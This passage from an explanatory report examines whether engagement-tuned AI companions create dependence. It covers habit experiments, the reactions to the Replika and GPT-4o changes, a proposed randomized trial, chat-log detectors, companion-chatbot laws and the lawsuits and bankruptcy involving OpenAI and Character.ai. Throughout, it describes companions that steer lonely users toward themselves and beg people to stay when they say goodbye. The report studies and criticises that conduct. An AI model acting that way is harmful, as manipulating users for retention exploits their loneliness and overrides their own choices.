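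Johnson reviews studies in which doctors who own part of a testing facility send more patients for tests. Patients of cardiologists who both diagnose heart disease and perform procedures are also more likely to have a procedure. A companion has the same conflict of interest when a lonely user asks it what to do that evening, since one answer is to keep talking to it. Researchers could ask the companion and a chatbot whose maker doesn't sell companionship the same question, and compare how often each suggests calling a friend. If the rates are the same, the companion isn't steering people towards itself in this way.

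### What phone-habit experiments can measure

These tests are about inducement. Measuring dependence requires other methods, some of which economists have already tried on phone use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. It defines addiction as a combination of habit, where using something now increases later use, and self-control problems, where people intend to cut down but don't. Participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers.

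To measure habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

The habit model from earlier shows why the period after the payments is the informative one. In that model, a person with an underlying need of one hour a week settled at two. Suppose a payment holds this person to one hour a week for three weeks. Without a habit, use would return to its old level as soon as the payments stopped, but with the habit it would be about 1.6 hours in the first week afterwards and 1.9 in the sixth.

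To measure self-control, the researchers gave other participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone happy with their habits would have no reason to do. Allcott and colleagues estimate from both results that people would use these apps 31% less without self-control problems. Those problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

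Offering companion users a way to limit their use could help distinguish Joan from Callum. Joan would demand a lot of money to give up her companion but wouldn't need a limit, while Callum might pay for one. But some people in Callum's position wouldn't realize they needed one. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and gave little thought to how their habits formed.

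People can also overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that social media overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, but they cite estimates of $50 billion or more for the value of a single platform to its users.

### When a companion changes or disappears

When a company changes a companion abruptly, researchers can compare its users before and after. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and the company removed erotic role-play worldwide. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting much more. But the negative share of all posts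 rose by 11 percentage points, after falling by one point over the same weeks of 2022.

A later version of this research, *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), also covers OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. De Freitas, a co-author, reports that both changes caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. For both products, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show these signs and to want the old version back.

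Only part of the anger over GPT-4o came from attachment. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, about 27% of which showed emotional attachment. The study concludes that people protested mainly because OpenAI forced the switch on them.

Do and colleagues examined 19 changes together, using unrelated Reddit communities, such as one about films, to account for general trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of stress by about 6%. Stress then eased at a rate that would cancel the increase in about two weeks, though this estimate is imprecise. When a change took away something that sustained the relationship, the odds of loneliness rose by an extra 35%. That would take the share of posts expressing loneliness from 10% to about 13%.

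These studies show how attached people were. To measure dependence, we would need to know whether former users were better or worse off months later. Reddit is a poor place to find out, because people who have moved on stop posting about their old companion. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if evidence showed that users had reacted badly, so their results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update.

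A removal may not separate people from their companion for long. Replika gave role-play back to existing users after seven weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate the model themselves.

Short outages could be a cleaner test of habit, since their timing is unrelated to events in users' lives. If a companion is habit-forming, people should use it slightly less in the days after an outage. If they use it more, they had probably been saving up things to talk about. Only the company has the records to check this, and an outage of a few hours is too short to reveal any effect on loneliness.

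### The decisive experiment

The most direct test would vary what a companion is tuned for. Researchers would tune two copies of one language model. For the engagement version, they would train a reward model to predict whether users come back, much as Chai did. For the well-being version, they would train one to predict what users report weeks later, such as whether they are less lonely, see other people as much as before and are glad of the time they spent. The two versions would have the same name, memory, speed and price, and participants wouldn't know which one they had.

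A third group would do some other daily activity. Without this group, the trial could show that one version is better than the other but not that either is better than having no companion. De Freitas notes that two of the strongest studies of whether companions replace human contact lacked a group without AI.

For six months, participants would use the companion as much or as little as they liked. The researchers would pay them only for answering surveys, so that their use would reflect how much they wanted it. An app would record the time they spent with this and other chatbots. Every two weeks, they would report their mood, loneliness, time with other people and any attempts to use the companion less. They would also name the smallest payment they would accept to give it up for two weeks. The researchers would then draw an offer at random, and anyone who had named that amount or less would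 have to give up the companion and would be paid the amount drawn. This gives people a reason to name their true price.

After six months, a random half of each companion group would take a planned four-week break while the rest kept using the companion. The table shows how we would expect results for the engagement version to differ from those for the well-being version under two explanations of the engagement version's appeal.

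| Measure | It creates dependence | It meets a need better |
|---|---|---|
| Use over six months | Higher | Higher |
| Payment needed to give it up | Higher | Higher |
| Loneliness and time with people | The same or worse | Better |
| Failed attempts to cut down | More | No more |
| Mood during the break | Drops, then recovers | Stays lower |
| After the break | More people return despite wanting to stop | More people return and are glad to |

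Higher use and a higher price would therefore not settle the question by themselves. The claim that tuning for engagement creates dependence would fail, at least for that product, if the engagement version left people less lonely and no more of them struggled to cut down. It would also fail if the two versions affected people equally, unless the tuning had been too weak to make the versions behave differently.

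### How many people the trial would need

For a simple comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For *d* = 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group, and for *d* = 0.06 it needs about 4,360.

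The larger sample is safer, because the effects may well be small. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, discussing emotions instead of politics lowered emotional health by 0.06 standard deviations. In the phone experiment, paying people to use social media less raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits tool raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. A trial with 1,570 people per group would have only about a 39% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

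If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for people's starting scores cuts the number needed by about half, to 2,220 per group, but dropout would cancel this reduction. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 11% of participants didn't finish. If 11% of those remaining left every month, half would be gone after six months, so a six-month trial would need to recruit about 4,500 people per group, or 13,500 in total. Among the half of each group that takes the break, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.085 or more.

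A larger sample doesn't help if the people who leave the study differ from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people use the well-being version, and it helps 100 of them so much that they lose interest in the study and stop answering. Those 100 have loneliness scores of 20 out of 100, while the other 900 average 40. The true average is 38, but the researchers would see 40 and miss the benefit to the people who left. They should keep surveying people who stop using the companion, and offer extra money to a random sample of those who stop answering.

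### Is it right to give people the engagement version?

Researchers running such a trial would be giving thousands of people a chatbot that the researchers themselves suspect is harmful. In their defense, nobody knows yet whether it is harmful, and companies already select chatbots for engagement without asking users to consent to an experiment. The researchers could leave out children and people in crisis, and an independent board could end the trial early if one group did clearly worse. But if the harm falls mostly on people in crisis, leaving them out would make the trial much less informative.

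A gentler design would recruit people who already use an engagement-tuned companion and offer a random half of them the well-being version, so nobody would face a new risk from engagement tuning. This would test whether switching reduces dependence. The result would be more useful to current users, but it wouldn't show what created the dependence. Switching could also upset participants, as it did Replika's users.

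The planned break needs care too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users get no closure when a company ends these relationships, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people beforehand reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were strongly attached. Participants should therefore know the dates from the start, keep their chat history and get the same companion back. The farewell should also be kind. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

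### Finding dependence in chat logs

Surveys can miss things that people reveal to the chatbot, so researchers would also want to search the conversations. In a study with thousands of participants, they would have to use software for most of that work. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open language models could find the 14 behaviors that human readers had labeled in donated chats. At least one method met their standard for 12 of the 14. No method detected the two rarest behaviors, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, which are among the most relevant to dependence.

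The accuracy scores come from test sets in which one message in five showed the behavior. In the real chats, people relied on the AI for emotional support in only about 1.4% of their messages. Suppose a detector finds 78% of these messages and 78% of its flags in the test set are correct, which would match the best score for this behavior. It would then wrongly flag about 5.4% of all other messages. In 1,000 real messages, it would correctly flag 11 of the 14 that show reliance and wrongly flag about 53 others, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. The true share may be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the test messages without the behavior hard to distinguish from those with it.

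Detectors of emotional talk have a similar problem in practice. The detector in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found 78% of the conversations that human reviewers had labeled as expressing something rather than asking for information or help with a task. But only 35% of the conversations it flagged had that label, mainly because people often mention their feelings while asking for something practical.

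OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and notes that small differences in method can change such figures significantly. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge whether the chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

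False alarms matter less when researchers compare two groups. Suppose a detector finds 80% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1% of one group and 2% of another are dependent, it would flag 1.8% and 2.6%, so the difference would still show. But this works only if the detector's error rates are the same in both groups. An engagement-tuned chatbot would probably draw more affectionate talk from everyone, including people like Joan, and a detector that confuses affection with dependence would then exaggerate the harm. To correct for this, people would have to read a random sample of conversations from each group.

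### Who has the data?

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their chats, but many won't. Nguyen and colleagues' data came from research that surveyed 303 Replika and Character.AI users. Of those, 167 agreed to donate their chats, and 130 provided more than screenshots. A few heavy users can also dominate the results. Five of the 114 records that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed contained 61% of the messages with signs of overreliance, so the findings might have been very different if those five people had refused.

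Companies could make most of the tests in this section possible without showing anyone a conversation. At a minimum, they would have to disclose:

- the signals they use to train the chatbot and to choose between versions, including ratings and return visits
- what they earn from a message, a month and an ad on each plan, and when this changed
- the dates of new versions, message limits and outages, with access to old versions for testing
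- the full distribution of use, including how many people delete the app and come back
- the results of any long-term tests that compared versions, covering everyone who started
- how they detect dependence, and how often human readers agree with the detector

OpenAI's published estimate of attachment is a start. But the company says its later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether attachment is growing.

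Studying the conversations themselves intrudes much more on privacy. People tell companions about affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and about friends who never agreed to take part in research. Removing names may not be enough, because a job and a divorce can identify someone. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models on their own computers and paraphrased every quotation. Researchers could also ask the company to run their analysis and return only totals. This would keep the chats private, but the researchers would have to trust the company to use complete data.

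Few outsiders can demand this data now. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the joint study by OpenAI and MIT took place because safety researchers at the company teamed up with the university. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, users have a legal right to a copy of their own data and can pass it on to researchers. The EU also lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users there, but most companion apps are far too small to qualify.

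People who sue a company can obtain its internal documents through the courts. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentions that a court has combined several cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Internal documents could show what managers knew when they chose a version of a product, but lawyers select them to win a case, not to measure how common a harm is.

Researchers could run the decisive experiment without a company's help by tuning an open model, like the one Kirk and colleagues used. But they would have far fewer conversations to train it on than a large company has, so the version they tuned for engagement might be less compelling than the products people already use.

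## Do current laws and lawsuits change the incentive?

Most laws on companion AI regulate what a chatbot tells its users. Few affect what a company earns when a user stays attached for another month, and those that do mostly protect children.

| Type of rule | Example | Effect on the gain from another month of attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | California, New York, the EU | Almost none for a product sold as an AI |
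| Crisis handling | California requires a published protocol for users who mention suicide | None; a company can comply and keep every tactic that retains users |
| Age limits | Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, adopted under legal pressure | Removes the gain from minors and leaves the gain from adults |
| Reminders in long conversations | Every three hours in California (known minors) and New York (everyone) | Very small |
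| Bans on manipulative design | Washington and Oregon, for minors | Reduces it, if someone enforces the ban |
| Reports to the government | California, from July 2027 | None; the reports don't cover use or retention |

The reminders are weak partly because few people talk long enough to get one. Even Claypool's high figure for Character.AI, 93 minutes a day, is about half the three-hour threshold. Callum, at two hours an evening, wouldn't reach it either. If he did, and took a break, the company would still collect his subscription and would spend a little less on computing.

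### What California left out

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. For users they know to be minors, they must also send break reminders and take reasonable measures against sexual images.

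The law doesn't restrict how a chatbot keeps people talking. An earlier version would have stopped companies from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) includes an opponent's quotation of that clause. It also notes that amendments removed a requirement for outside audits, each with a published summary. Some online safety advocates and a California pediatricians' group withdrew their support over the changes, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

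The dropped clause would have directly addressed the company's gain, but it was too broad. Read literally, it covered Linky's random card draws and also any improvement that a company advertised as a reason to use its chatbot more, whether or not that use helped people.

The required reports won't show whether users are trying to leave. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and describe their protocols. Under the law, the reports may include only this information.

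Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law firm ZwillGen points out that these sums could add up over repeated interactions. But a company can avoid these payments by sending the reminders and notices, which cost almost nothing.

In September 2026 California added more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). A limit restrains use more than a reminder does, but a company that sells subscriptions still has a reason to get teenagers to come back the next day.

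### Laws that name the tactics

Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026, with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law targets "manipulative engagement techniques", which Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, a version of the bill from before final passage, defines as techniques that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Oregon's law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

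Washington's law restricts one way companion chatbots can earn revenue from minors. According to a summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, a chatbot may not ask a minor for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A company could still charge a teenager for a subscription, but the companion couldn't say that their relationship depended on it.

California's and Washington's laws protect users the company knows are minors, and Washington's also covers products directed to minors. A company unsure of its users' ages therefore has a reason not to find out. McGuire's definition of induced demand raised the same problem.

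The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim *or the effect* of distorting people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. This is close to the standard of informed demand, since applying it means considering what people would have decided without the manipulation. But significant harm is hard to prove for someone like Callum, because researchers can't yet say how much long use harms people on average. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small company with revenue of $30 million would therefore risk a fine of about $2 million.

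China's internet regulator proposed the most direct rule in a draft published in December 2025. It would bar companies offering humanlike AI from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and assess whether they were becoming dependent. The ban on design goals addresses what a company selects for, which none of the American laws described here does. To enforce it, officials would need to see the company's training signals and test results. Assessing dependence would also require companies to monitor users' emotions more closely, and a company could use that information to keep users attached.

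New York's law, passed in 2025, applies to adults but is much narrower. It requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### The suits against OpenAI and the federal inquiry

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and then abused that trust. The alleged abuses include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for younger users and will keep adding safeguards.

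The suits rest on consumer protection law, so the states don't need a statute about companions. Scripps News reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) that the states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. The court orders could matter more than the penalties. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to choose between versions of ChatGPT by how often people return. But the harms alleged are mostly crises and bad advice, and OpenAI could address those while still gaining from ordinary users' attachment.

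The amounts at stake may be large. The eight states' suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, as Levy notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and dozens of private suits are under way.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. It doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), are part of a separate investigation.

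### Liability as a price

Economists often treat legal liability as a price on causing harm. A company that expects to pay more in damages than it earns from a harmful tactic has a financial reason to drop it.

In the earlier churn example, raising monthly retention from 80% to 85% added $16.67 to the value of each subscriber. Suppose that a company achieves this by having its companion beg people to stay, and that the law makes it liable for the resulting dependence. If a share *s* of subscribers each recover an average of *D* dollars, the tactic stops paying when

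*sD* > $16.67

| Award to each successful user | Share of subscribers who must win to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 60 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| $5 million | 1 in 300,000 |

Few people who become dependent are likely to sue. If the tactic makes 1 subscriber in 100 dependent, and 1 in 50 of those sues and wins, then 1 subscriber in 5,000 recovers damages. If each award is $1,000, the company expects to pay 20 cents per subscriber and gain $16.67. The award would have to be about $83,000 to make the tactic unprofitable. For this reason, economists who study deterrence recommend setting damages above the actual harm when most victims never recover anything.

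California's SB 243 doesn't make companies pay damages when a companion chatbot begs an adult to stay, because it allows damages only for violations of its own rules, and those rules don't prohibit this.

The last row of the table roughly represents a suit over a death. Deaths are rare, but a few large awards could outweigh the gain from hundreds of thousands of subscribers. A company facing this risk would first improve its crisis handling, which might prevent deaths without making users less attached. These suits would discourage companies from fostering attachment only if courts treated it as part of the cause and companies couldn't tell in advance which attached users were in danger.

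### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits from families who accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. One of the teenagers was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after a romantic relationship with one of the company's characters. The terms are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with what the company earned from its users.

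Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Liability alone does not seem to explain the failure. The company said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). It had a huge number of devoted users but earned too little from them to cover its computing costs.

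At an auction in December, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports both deals, which still need court approval, and a hearing set for December 7 and 8. About $24.7 million of Smirks and Pangs's bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

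The bankrupt chatbot startup's sale would transfer adults' accounts, characters and chat histories to the buyer so that people can continue their conversations, but would exclude under-18s' accounts. Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block a sale in November over children's privacy, as Harrison Dupré describes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). They said the company had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

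The winning bid therefore comes to about $1.70 for each adult American account, including the brand and the AI models. If 1 user in 500 recovered $1,000, the company would owe $2 per user, more than the buyer is paying for the account. The subscription example needed $83,000 awards because each subscriber was worth much more. For an app whose users mostly pay nothing, modest liability could exceed everything the company hopes to earn, and the app would probably close rather than improve.

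Bankruptcy also limits how much a company pays in damages. Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, so people with claims against it would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside its other creditors. The buyer would be liable mainly for its own conduct after the sale. A company with few assets can risk a harmful tactic, keep the profits if it succeeds and leave the damages unpaid if it fails. Liability is a better deterrent when a richer company is also responsible. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, was also a party to the settlements.

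### Vague rules, free speech and people who benefit

Companies object that they can't tell what the laws cover. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that even under SB 243, companies may be unsure whether repeated conversations with a customer count as a "sustained" relationship, especially for general-purpose chatbots. Legislators could make the laws clearer by banning specific conduct, such as a plea to stay after the user says goodbye. Outsiders can test for that, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But companies can then switch to tactics that aren't listed, such as promising "one more thing".

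The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to SB 243's engagement clause on free-speech grounds. It argued that a blanket limit on encouraging use would have to pass the strictest constitutional test, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify imposing the limit on adults. The trials so far give this argument some support because they found small average effects, but they can't rule out severe harm to a minority. A ban on pleading with people who are trying to leave also restricts much less speech than the dropped clause would have.

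Courts also haven't settled how far the US Constitution protects what a chatbot says. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to rule, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could decide. Laws limited to minors may be easier to defend, but courts can block them too. The Senate's analysts noted in September 2025 that an injunction was already blocking California's design code for children's online services.

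For Joan, the most important objection is that companies may respond to laws and lawsuits by cutting people off. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors applied even to any it was helping. A rule against particular tactics carries less of this risk, because a company can obey it and still serve everyone. Liability for dependence itself carries more risk, because a company that had to pay whenever a user became dependent, and couldn't easily tell Joan from Callum, would have a reason to turn both away.
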